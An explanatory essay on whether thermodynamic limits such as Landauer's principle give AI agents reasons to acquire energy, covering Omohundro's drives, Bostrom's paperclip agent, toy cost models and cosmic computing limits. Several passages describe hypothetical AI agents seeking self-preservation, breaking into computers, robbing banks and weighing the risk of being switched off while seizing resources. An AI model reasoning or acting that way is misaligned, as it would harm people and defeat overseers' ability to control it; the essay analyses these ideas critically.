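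Search accounts for nearly all the energy when the product is information. A software fix of 2,000 characters contains at most 16,000 bits, which take a minimum of 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules to erase, but the model that Luo and colleagues tested used about 3 megajoules per bug. Much of that energy went to reading files, running commands and testing. On the competition maths problems, letting the model reason at length before answering raised energy use by 75%. Developing AI models also involves a lot of searching that isn't visible in the finished product. Ostrovsky reports that final training runs made up less than a quarter of research computing at each of three AI companies, and the rest went to things like experiments and abandoned models.

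Making the materials for a brick building would probably still take more energy than planning it. Firing a million bricks takes several trillion joules, enough for the same model to work on more than a million software bugs.

### Targets made of single molecules

The physical minimums become important when a target specifies what individual molecules must do. A mole of argon at room temperature fills about 24 litres and has an entropy of 155 joules per kelvin, or 1.6 × 10²⁵ bits. Specifying a brick's position to a millimetre and each of its three angles to one part in a thousand takes about 80 bits, so a building of a million bricks takes 80 million. Specifying the exact microscopic state of the gas takes 2 × 10¹⁷ times as many bits, even though the building contains far more atoms, because the building's design doesn't specify where the atoms in each brick must be.

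In 1989 Seth Lloyd concluded that a Maxwell's demon with a memory on a human scale could lower the entropy of a gas by only a negligible amount. Without raising entropy elsewhere, a demon can lower the entropy of its surroundings only by as much entropy as its memory can take on. A petabyte of blank memory holds 8 × 10¹⁵ bits. Using all of it on the mole of argon would remove one part in two billion of the gas's entropy, which is equivalent to cooling the gas by about two millionths of a degree. Pumps and refrigerators avoid this limit because they export entropy as heat without measuring any molecules, but they can't put each molecule in a chosen place.

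A demon could keep going by clearing its memory whenever it filled up. Clearing 1.6 × 10²⁵ bits takes at least 46,000 joules, about as much as 42 chatbot queries. Handling that many bits would be much harder than supplying this minimum energy. Recording them once at 10¹⁵ bits per second would take 500 years, and each measurement would be out of date almost immediately because the molecules collide billions of times a second. Clearing the records would also take about 130 megawatt-hours on hardware that used ten million times the Landauer bound.

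Holding molecules in place by feedback can require enormous power even at the physical minimum. For example, a controller might have to keep every molecule in a mole of dissolved sugar, about 340 grams, within about a nanometre of its own assigned point. Sugar molecules diffuse in water at about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ square metres per second, so the controller would need at least 1.5 billion nats of information per second for each molecule, under the limit that Leighton and colleagues derived for freely diffusing particles. Erasing this information for the whole mole at 300 K would take nearly 4 terawatts, compared with the tens of gigawatts that Ostrovsky gives for all the world's AI computing. Freezing the solution solid would keep the molecules close to their places without feedback, and only the freezer would need continuing power.

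## Does the cost give an AI with a limited goal a reason to acquire resources?

The thermodynamic cost of steering gives an AI with a limited goal a reason to obtain some energy, but not to keep obtaining more. A limited goal is one that an agent can finish, such as making a fixed number of objects, or keep meeting at a fixed standard, such as holding a room at 20 °C. The best-known arguments that AI systems would gather resources come from economics and decision theory, and they would still apply if erasing a bit released no heat.

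### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's paperclips

In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that anything an agent does, whether computing or building, uses space, time, matter and free energy, and that having more of these helps it achieve almost any goal. He concluded that self-improving AI systems would have a drive to acquire resources, alongside drives towards efficiency, self-preservation and creativity. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) defines a drive as a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it.

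Omohundro's standard example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. He explained in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) that the robot could use more computing power to run its algorithms and more money to buy chess books and hire tutors. It would therefore have a reason to break into computers and rob banks.

Omohundro's argument relies on the fact that machines need fuel, not on thermodynamics, even though free energy is on his list. In *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, Omohundro (2007) used Landauer's principle to explain how a machine could use less energy by computing reversibly. He thought something similar could apply to construction. A machine that knew the position of every atom could capture the energy released as each bond formed, much as regenerative braking does in a car. (Eric Drexler, a nanotechnology researcher in the audience, objected that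 the manufacturing device Omohundro went on to describe could not work reversibly.) Omohundro discussed the drive to acquire resources later in the talk, without using Landauer's principle.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that advanced technology could make matter and free energy useful for almost any goal. An agent could use them to think faster, keep running longer, or build backups and defences. He also expected getting more of them to become much easier. After building one space probe that can copy itself, an agent could gradually reach much of the observable universe with little further effort. So even an agent that cared only about its home planet might gather resources elsewhere to plan better for it and protect it.

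Bostrom's most extreme example is an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, the agent can't be completely certain that there are 32 and that they all meet the specification, so it can use extra resources to check, and then check again. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if gathering resources has no downside that matters to the agent and nothing else would serve its goal better, it will keep gathering them and checking. Bostrom doesn't derive this from Landauer's principle or any other minimum on energy use.

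### A thermodynamic version of the argument

An argument that does start from thermodynamics could go like this:

1. Making an outcome narrower or more reliable takes more free energy.
2. A system that steers robustly favours narrower and more reliable outcomes.
3. Such a system therefore always has a use for more free energy.
4. It will therefore try to obtain more than it has.

A narrower or more reliable outcome often takes more free energy, but the increases can be tiny. Placing a brick ten times more precisely adds about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules to the minimum free energy required, and eliminating the last few errors from a slow reset adds even less.

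The argument for acquiring resources is strongest when it is about reliability. A robust steering system doesn't have to favour narrower outcomes. A thermostat that reliably holds a room within half a degree of 20 °C does nothing to hold it within a tenth of a degree. But an agent that maximises its chance of success, such as Bostrom's paperclip agent, gains from every increase in the probability that it has hit its target, even though it can't make that target narrower than 32 paperclips.

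A system with a fixed target doesn't always have a use for more energy. Reaching the target takes a finite amount of energy, and although holding it can take a continuing supply, that supply doesn't have to grow over time. This need gives the system a reason to protect its supply, but not to increase it.

The last step assumes that the agent doesn't already have enough resources. One kilowatt-hour is enough energy for about 10²⁷ bit resets at the Landauer bound, so an agent whose owner provides mains electricity can meet the physical minimum energy requirement of almost any everyday task without acquiring anything.

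*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* distinguishes the claim that certain resources would help with many goals from the claim that agents would pursue them. Its author, David Thorstad, would find more money useful but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. This argument is weaker against an agent that cares only about paperclips. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* gives some support to the idea that money, energy and computing power are worth acquiring whatever an agent's goals are, but it acknowledges that its proofs rest on very demanding conditions, none of which concerns thermodynamics.

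### How much reliability is worth paying for?

A simple model illustrates how much energy an agent should spend on making sure it meets a limited goal. The model's round numbers don't describe any real AI, and neither Omohundro nor Bostrom uses it.

Suppose the agent's probability of failure is

ε = ε₀ e^(−E/E₀),

where ε₀ is the probability of failure if it does no checking, E is the energy it spends on checking, and E₀ is the energy that cuts the remaining risk by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Several physical processes follow a rule of this shape, including a particle's chance of hopping over an energy barrier. So do repeated tests that each catch a fixed share of the remaining mistakes.

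If success is worth V to the agent and each unit of energy costs it c, the net value of spending E is

V(1 − ε₀ e^(−E/E₀)) − cE.

At first, another unit of energy is worth more than it costs. Its value then falls exponentially, and the agent should stop when the value has dropped to c. This happens at

E_best = E₀ ln(ε₀V/(cE₀)),

which leaves a failure probability of cE₀/V. (If ε₀V is smaller than cE₀, checking isn't worthwhile at all.)

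The table assumes that the agent fails one time in ten without checking, that E₀ is one kilowatt-hour, and that a kilowatt-hour costs 10 cents.

| Value of success (dollars) | Best amount of energy (kilowatt-hours) | Remaining chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 1 in 10 thousand |
| 1 million | 13.8 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 billion | 20.7 | 1 in 10 billion |

Making success a million times more valuable only triples the energy worth spending, because the best amount grows with the logarithm of V.

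We can also use the model to estimate how much of this demand comes from physics. The natural energy scale for resisting thermal noise is kT, so suppose that E₀ is kT at 300 K. With 1,000 dollars at stake and the same electricity price, the agent should stop after using about 69 kT, or 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Even if physics required a million times more energy for the same reliability, the agent should stop at about 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules, which is still far too little to give it a reason to acquire a power station.

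The logarithmic cost depends on each unit of energy removing the same fraction of the remaining risk. Real checks often don't meet this condition because they share a flaw. If the agent has misunderstood what counts as a paperclip, it will repeat the mistake in every test. More tests of that kind can't reduce this part of the risk, so that risk gives the agent no reason to run them.

### When extra resources are free

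As the cost c falls towards zero, the best amount of energy rises without limit. When c is exactly zero, as it is for Bostrom's paperclip agent, there is no best amount, because each additional check still raises the chance of success a little.

The paperclip agent gains extremely little by continuing. In the 1,000-dollar example, an agent that has already spent 100 kilowatt-hours would gain about 2 × 10⁻⁴² dollars of expected value from the next one. If each kilowatt-hour cost the agent even a trillionth of a dollar, it should stop at 32 kilowatt-hours. The paperclip agent keeps going because it can take more resources without any penalty, and the energy each check requires has very little to do with it.

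But an agent that cares only about paperclips isn't put off by an electricity bill that somebody else pays. For such an agent, c is above zero only if its designers have built a penalty into its goal, or if obtaining energy puts the paperclips at risk. For example, people might notice the agent taking over their computers and switch it off. If each extra kilowatt-hour added a one-in-a-million chance of losing the paperclips, the agent should stop at about 11.5 kilowatt-hours, however valuable the paperclips were. A very capable agent, though, might face little risk, and might even use the resources to reduce that risk.

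Omohundro said in the 2007 Summit talk that designers could give AI systems goals that limit resource use, but that the systems would always be under some pressure to increase their resources. In the model, whether that pressure remains depends on how the designers write the limit. The agent has no reason to go beyond the best amount if every kind of resource carries a penalty that it counts as a loss. But if the penalty covers electricity and not rented computers in another country, c is still zero for the rented computers, and the agent has the same reason as before to use them.

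Each time the cost c halves, the best amount of energy in the example rises by 0.69 kilowatt-hours. If c halved every year for ever, the agent would keep acquiring energy for ever, as Bostrom suggests, but only at 0.69 kilowatt-hours a year. Rapid expansion requires the cost to be practically zero from the start. Bostrom also allows that acquiring resources may not be worthwhile for agents without a low-cost way to do it, and that a latecomer may find that competitors have already taken everything within reach.

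### Inefficient machines and stronger disturbances

No real machine runs anywhere near the physical minimum, so real machines need power stations. This makes the thermodynamic argument stronger in practice. Suppose the agent checks its work with ordinary chatbot queries that use 1,100 joules each, and each query catches nine-tenths of the remaining mistakes. With 1,000 dollars at stake, it should make about seven queries, using 7,600 joules. This is more than 10²² times the 69 kT it would need at the thermal scale, though the electricity still costs only about a fiftieth of a cent.

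Some limited goals need far more energy than this. When an ordinary computer searches for a password, each extra bit doubles the work. At the rate that gave 80 kilowatt-hours for a 60-bit password, a 100-bit password would take about 88,000 terawatt-hours, nearly three times the electricity the world generates in a year. An agent whose only goal was to find that password would have a strong reason to acquire a huge amount of energy, if success was worth more to it than the 9 trillion dollars the electricity would cost. This seems to me the best case for the view that even modest-sounding goals can lead to large-scale resource acquisition. But the search takes this much energy because the agent doesn't know the password and because of the hardware it uses. The physical minimum for clearing a 100-bit record is 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. The agent also has no further use for the energy after it finds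 the password.

A fixed target requires a growing supply of power if the disturbances keep growing. For example, if a bead's random motion becomes twice as strong, a controller needs twice the power to keep it in the same place by feedback.

The most worrying disturbances come from rivals who want to undo what the agent has done. Thermal noise doesn't respond to the agent's plans, but a rival can look for the weakest point. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that the agent spends E on defence, a rival spends R on attack, and the agent fails with probability R/(R + E). For a fixed R, the agent's best amount is

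E_best = √(VR/c) − R.

If the rival uses 100 kilowatt-hours and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the agent should use 900 kilowatt-hours when success is worth 1,000 dollars, and about 31,500 when it is worth a million. In the checking model, the same rise in value only doubled the amount. Rivalry can therefore make an agent with a limited goal want far more resources.

If resources have a cost, there is still a limit on how much the agent should spend. In this model it never gains by spending more than a quarter of what success is worth, however hard the rival attacks, and it should give up entirely once the rival's spending reaches V/c. If resources are free, there is no limit in this model either.

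### Using less energy instead

An agent that is short of energy can also learn to use less. Omohundro's *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007) predicts that the efficiency drive will lead to reversible computation and to "adiabatic" physical action, in which changes are made so gradually that they waste hardly any energy. His 2013 essay points out that an agent has to discover an improvement only once but benefits from it for the rest of its existence, so it has a reason to look for improvements early.

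Under Omohundro's "resource balance principle," an agent should move resources to wherever an extra unit adds most to its expected success, until an extra unit would add the same everywhere. By the same reasoning, it should compare the gain from obtaining another joule with the gain from saving one. Current chips use about ten million times the Landauer bound, so there is a lot of energy to save.

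Greater efficiency doesn't always reduce total energy use. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, expect AI to make industry more efficient but warn of the Jevons paradox, in which cheaper production leads people to produce so much more that total energy use rises. They argue that an AI-run economy could do this at machine speed.

For a limited goal, greater efficiency normally reduces total energy use. If a better method of checking halves E₀ in the 1,000-dollar example, the best amount of energy to use falls from 6.9 to 3.8 kilowatt-hours, even though the agent's risk of failure also falls. The Jevons paradox occurs only when there are enough other things worth doing with the energy saved. An economy has plenty of these, but an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips doesn't.

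### Does thermodynamics favour growth?

Zhu and Zhu go further and claim that thermodynamics requires complex systems to grow. They call this growth one of the "innate, physical imperatives of the universe", arguing that open systems naturally evolve to increase the flow of energy through them. If this were a law, an AI would grow regardless of its goal.

The second law doesn't make growth compulsory, because it puts no lower limit on how fast entropy has to rise. A compressed gas behind a good piston can keep its free energy for years. Zhu and Zhu's own forecasts also conflict with the claim, since one of their four possible futures would be impossible if physics required growth. In that future, society uses regulation to keep the energy that AI saves instead of using it for more computing, and total energy use settles below its old level.

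*Instrumental convergence without agency*, a forum essay, makes a more careful argument from physics. It uses constructor theory, the study of which physical transformations are possible, to work out what any system must do to maintain itself over a long period. Such a system has to take in resources, get rid of waste and carry a stored recipe for its own repair. This is as true of bacteria as of a dangerous AI. The essay concludes that whether a system will also plan to gather resources, or resist human control, is a separate question that requires a theory of how it makes decisions. It adds that today's AI systems already meet the physical requirements because people supply the power and repair the machines. An AI can therefore need resources without having to acquire them itself.

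Thermodynamics has also been used to argue against expansion. Sebastian (2026), in *Against Grabby Expansion*, claims that the energy needed to extend a civilisation's reach rises faster than the reach itself, so expanding civilisations die out while those that settle into a steady state survive. In Sebastian's simulation, the steady civilisations last 4.5 times as long. But Sebastian built the rising energy requirement into the simulation, and acknowledges that the result is therefore not independent evidence. Bostrom assumes nearly the opposite, that with self-copying probes each further step would take few resources. Landauer's principle can't settle this disagreement because it sets a minimum energy for erasing information, not for crossing space.

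*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) comes closest to establishing a real link between thermodynamic limits and resource acquisition. It proposes measuring an AI by how many bits it learns about its environment per joule, and separately by how much influence its actions have on the environment per joule. Because an agent with a finite memory must eventually erase old records, Landauer's principle limits how much it can learn from each joule it dissipates. The limit doesn't hold if the agent keeps receiving blank memory from outside, but then blank memory is another resource it has to obtain.

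*Bits per joule*, a post about the paper, distinguishes between an AI that improves by using its resources more efficiently and one that improves by acquiring more. The thermodynamic limit means that efficiency gains must eventually end, after which an agent would need more energy to learn faster. The post calls its conclusions about self-improving AI speculative, and notes that acquisition also has a physical limit, because the speed of light makes it hard for a very large agent to act as a single unit. An agent with 32 paperclips to count could make enormous efficiency gains before it reached the thermodynamic limit, and would then have no use for learning faster.

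## Does the answer change when a goal has no upper limit?

An agent whose goal has no upper limit can always use more free energy. Its goal might be to perform as many computations as possible, or to put as much matter in order as possible. The Landauer bound limits how many bits the agent can erase with a given amount of free energy.

### How many erasures a joule allows

Erasing a random bit at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2, so a store of free energy E allows at most

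N = E/(kT ln 2)

erasures. A one-kilowatt-hour battery holds 3.6 million joules, enough for 1.25 × 10²⁷ erasures at 300 K or 1.25 × 10²⁹ at 3 K. The battery's last joule allows as many erasures as its first. The paperclip agent's checks are different, because each one adds less certainty than the one before.

Refrigerating the computer doesn't produce the hundredfold gain because, as with the superconducting memory at 4.2 K, even an ideal refrigerator uses up the whole saving when it moves the heat into a warm room. As Garrett (2026) explains in *Slysh haloes*, moving heat Q from temperature T to warmer surroundings at T_room takes work of at least Q(T_room − T)/T, which is 99 times Q for a computer at 3 K in a room at 300 K.

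If the surroundings are at 3 K, the computer needs no refrigerator. A joule of heat released at 3 K carries away 100 times as much entropy as a joule released at 300 K, so it can clear 100 times as many bits. Surroundings this cold exist in space. By Garrett's figures, an object 100 times as far from the Sun as the Earth settles at about 28 K, and one 550 times as far at 12 K.

Cold computers need a lot of material, though, because cold surfaces radiate heat slowly. Radiating one watt takes about a thousandth of a square metre of radiator at 300 K, and 425 square metres at 12 K. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, studied computers that surround a star and run on its light. Halving the temperature of such a shell roughly doubles its rate of computation but takes sixteen times the area, and so about sixteen times the mass.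 Wright concludes that the best use of limited mass is generally a small, hot structure close to the star. Garrett accepts this scaling but suggests that material need not be the main constraint, and that a civilisation limited by energy would do better to build cold. Garrett adds that nobody can know in advance which constraint a civilisation would face. The exchange rate doesn't resolve this, because it gives the value of a joule but not of a kilogram.

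### Waiting for the universe to cool

If a joule allows more erasures in colder surroundings, an agent might do best to save its energy until the universe has cooled. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, propose that advanced civilisations are already doing this. They call it aestivation, the word for an animal's sleep through a hot summer, and offer it as a reason we see no aliens.

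Space is full of faint radiation left over from the early universe, now at 2.7 K. The expansion of the universe cools this radiation exponentially, but the cooling has a limit. An accelerating universe has a horizon, from beyond which nothing can ever reach us, and the horizon itself gives off radiation at about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K. The background should reach this temperature in roughly a trillion years. A joule would then allow about 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it does today, so converting the Earth's mass to energy would allow more erasures than converting the whole observable universe would now.

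The full 10³⁰-fold gain is probably out of reach. At around 10⁻⁸ K, quantum effects replace heat as the main cause of memory errors, and Sandberg and colleagues' more realistic case stops there. That temperature is about 270 million times lower than today's, so the gain is about 270 million-fold. They calculate that the ordinary matter in a supercluster, a huge group of galaxies, would be enough for 10⁹³ erasures at that temperature. Near the final temperature it would be enough for 10¹¹⁵, but the civilisation would have to wait 100 quadrillion years after each erasure for the heat to radiate away.

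The civilisation would also have to use its energy slowly, because its own waste heat warms it. If it used energy at one-sixteenth the rate, its temperature would halve and the total number of erasures it could perform would double.

To explain why we see no aliens, the aestivation hypothesis needs six assumptions. The first four are that some civilisations matured long before ours, can expand over large volumes of space, have solved their internal coordination problems, and can hold their territory against rivals. The other two are that at least some of these civilisations choose to aestivate, and that their aestivation is almost invisible from outside.

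A civilisation that is saving its energy for later could leave most stars alone while it waited. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a typical star radiates away less than a thousandth of its mass over its lifetime, which is a small loss if the civilisation can later convert the rest into energy. But it would want to stop matter from escaping into the space between galaxies, and to prevent younger civilisations from using up resources, so it would still have a reason to take control of resources early.

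### Why using energy early need not waste it

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that a civilisation can put its entropy into anything that has less than the maximum entropy for its energy, not just into the background radiation. They call this shortfall *negentropy*, and one bit of it is enough to erase one bit of information, whatever the temperature of space.

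For example, suppose one block of metal is at 400 K and another is at 200 K, and each takes 1,000 joules to warm by one degree. An ideal engine runs on the heat flowing between them and drives a machine that erases bits and releases its heat into the colder block. By the time both blocks reach 300 K, they have taken up the entropy of 1.2 × 10²⁵ bits. The calculation doesn't involve the background temperature.

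Even with a battery, a civilisation can in principle start erasing bits now without reducing its eventual total, provided it keeps the waste heat until its surroundings have cooled. Suppose it has a one-kilowatt-hour battery, whose energy would allow 100 times as many erasures at 3 K as at 300 K. If it uses the battery now and releases the heat into a large, perfectly insulated block at 300 K, it gets 1.25 × 10²⁷ erasures, and the 3.6 million joules are still in the block. Once the surroundings have cooled to 3 K, an ideal engine can turn 99% of that heat back into work, enough for another 1.24 × 10²⁹ erasures. The total is 1.25 × 10²⁹, the same as if the civilisation had saved the battery until then.

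According to Bennett and colleagues, waiting helps only when two conditions hold. The civilisation must control all the matter it can reach, well enough to stop that matter from wasting free energy, and it must have used up every difference within that matter, leaving it all at the same temperature. The only remaining source of work is then the temperature gap between this matter and the cooling background. The civilisation does better to let the gap grow and use it once, because the yield depends on the square of the gap. If it uses the gap as fast as it opens, it gains almost nothing, since acting twice as often halves the gap each time and so cuts each yield to a quarter.

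The reply seems right about the physics, and Sandberg confirmed that it summarised the original argument fairly. But the reply relies on nearly perfect engines and insulation that lasts for billions of years. A civilisation whose heat leaked away would still lose something by acting early. Bennett and colleagues also warn that the simple model behind both arguments treats the background as an infinite heat bath, and it may not be one.

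Later authors treat the hypothesis as disputed. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) notes that critics have objected to it on thermodynamic grounds and because waiting means giving up other opportunities. Garrett cites the reply and adds that even a sleeping civilisation needs machines that keep watch and compute now. In *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, Hanson argues that a civilisation should run its computers slowly because slower operations waste less, which is a reason to start as soon as possible.

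The reply weakens the case for waiting but strengthens the case for acquiring resources. As the background cools, even matter that is useless today becomes warmer than its surroundings, and an engine can run on the temperature difference. Bennett and colleagues therefore see the cooling as an additional incentive to take control of as much of the universe as possible. They extend the argument to civilisations that want to arrange matter, for instance into galaxy-sized art projects, where friction plays the role that errors play in computing.

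### Computing without erasing

Unlike erasures, the logical steps of a reversible computer need no minimum free energy. Without noise, an agent that wanted only to compute might therefore continue forever on a finite store of free energy. But heat and imperfect controls introduce errors, and correcting them means moving entropy out of the computer, which eventually uses up the store.

Levitin and Toffoli show in *Thermodynamic cost of reversible computing* that each step must remove at least as much entropy as noise has added. If each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping at each step, noise adds about 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ bits of entropy per bit per step. The one-kilowatt-hour battery could then keep a single bit correct for at most 6 × 10³¹ steps at 300 K. With a one-in-a-trillion chance, the limit is 3 × 10³⁷ steps. Better hardware can therefore do about half a million times as much computing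 with the same energy, but the total stays finite unless errors stop completely.

Czartowski and Binder (2026), in *Energetic Costs of Subspace Quantum Error Correction*, describe error correction in a quantum computer as an "entropy pump" that moves uncertainty out of the protected data and into a record of which errors occurred. The correcting operations can be reversible, but clearing the record takes at least kT times the record's entropy in energy. A real machine may need more, because it usually stores the raw results of its checks, which can take many more bits than a compressed description of the error.

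A noisy computer that never resets its bits soon fails, however large it is. Aharonov, Ben-Or and colleagues prove in *Limitations of Noisy Reversible Computation* that if each bit flips with probability p at each step, the machine keeps at most a fraction (1 − 2p)² of its information per step. If p is 1%, a machine that starts with a million known bits has less than one bit of information left after 342 steps, and one that starts with a trillion lasts only twice as long.

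Baumann, Stein and Linnhoff-Popien (2026), in *The Fundamental Memory Ceiling of Noisy Quantum Reservoirs*, study noisy quantum systems that reset a fixed number of quantum bits at every step and don't use measurements to choose their corrections. The longest possible memory in these systems grows exponentially with the number of resets per step and doesn't depend on the size of the system. In their example, where each bit has a 5% chance of flipping per step, five resets per step preserve a stored bit for more than 300 steps, and fifteen preserve it for more than two million. Resetting fifteen random bits at 300 K takes at least 4.3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules.

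Running slowly reduces friction but gives errors more time to build up. Suppose a step that lasts a time t dissipates energy a/t through friction and bt through correcting errors, where a and b depend on the machine. The total reaches its minimum of 2√(ab) when t = √(a/b). If stored energy is the scarce resource, the agent should run at this speed, and a store E allows at most E/(2√(ab)) steps.

### A limit on all future computing

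Even an agent that took everything within reach would eventually run out of free energy. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman imagine machines that spread out at nearly the speed of light, convert matter into radiation and send the energy back. The expansion of the universe puts distant matter out of reach and weakens the returning radiation. At most, about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules could ever arrive. Dividing this by kT ln 2 at the temperature of the horizon gives 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits.

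By coincidence, *Computational capacity of the universe* gives nearly the same number, 10¹²⁰, for the maximum number of operations that all the matter in the universe could have performed since the Big Bang. Krauss and Starkman's limit assumes that processing each bit uses kT ln 2 of energy, so a reversible computer could perform more logical steps than the limit allows. If computing power kept doubling every 18 months, civilisation would reach the limit within about 600 years.

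### How the goal determines the demand

Thermodynamics determines how much an agent can do with a joule and when it is best to use it, but whether the agent wants another joule depends on its goal. Suppose an agent wants to perform 10⁵⁰ erasures and then stop. At 300 K, an ideal computer could do this with the energy the Sun gives off in about 12 minutes. A computer that used ten million times the Landauer bound would need about 240 years of the Sun's output. In either case, the agent would have no use for a second star. An agent that wanted as many erasures as possible would, even though it would get the same number of erasures per joule.

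Sandberg and colleagues also assume, rather than derive from physics, that nearly all goals benefit from more resources, citing Bostrom among others. In a footnote, they allow that civilisations with bounded goals might stay at home and wait, since their own region would eventually satisfy those goals, though expanding neighbours could put them at risk.

A goal can also lack an upper limit without creating unlimited demand for energy. Suppose an agent gives up an amount of value c for each joule it acquires. If every bit erasure is worth the same amount v and takes the minimum energy, kT ln 2, a joule is worth v/(kT ln 2). The agent should acquire all the energy it can if this is more than c, and none if it is less. Cooling the surroundings from 300 K to 3 K makes a joule worth 100 times as much, so an agent that should acquire no energy at 300 K might do better to acquire all it can at 3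 K.

Now suppose the value of N erasures is V ln N, so each doubling of N adds the same value. This value also grows without limit, but an extra joule is worth only V/E to an agent that already has E joules. The agent should stop at E = V/c. This result doesn't depend on temperature, so colder surroundings would let the agent perform more erasures but give it no reason to acquire more energy.
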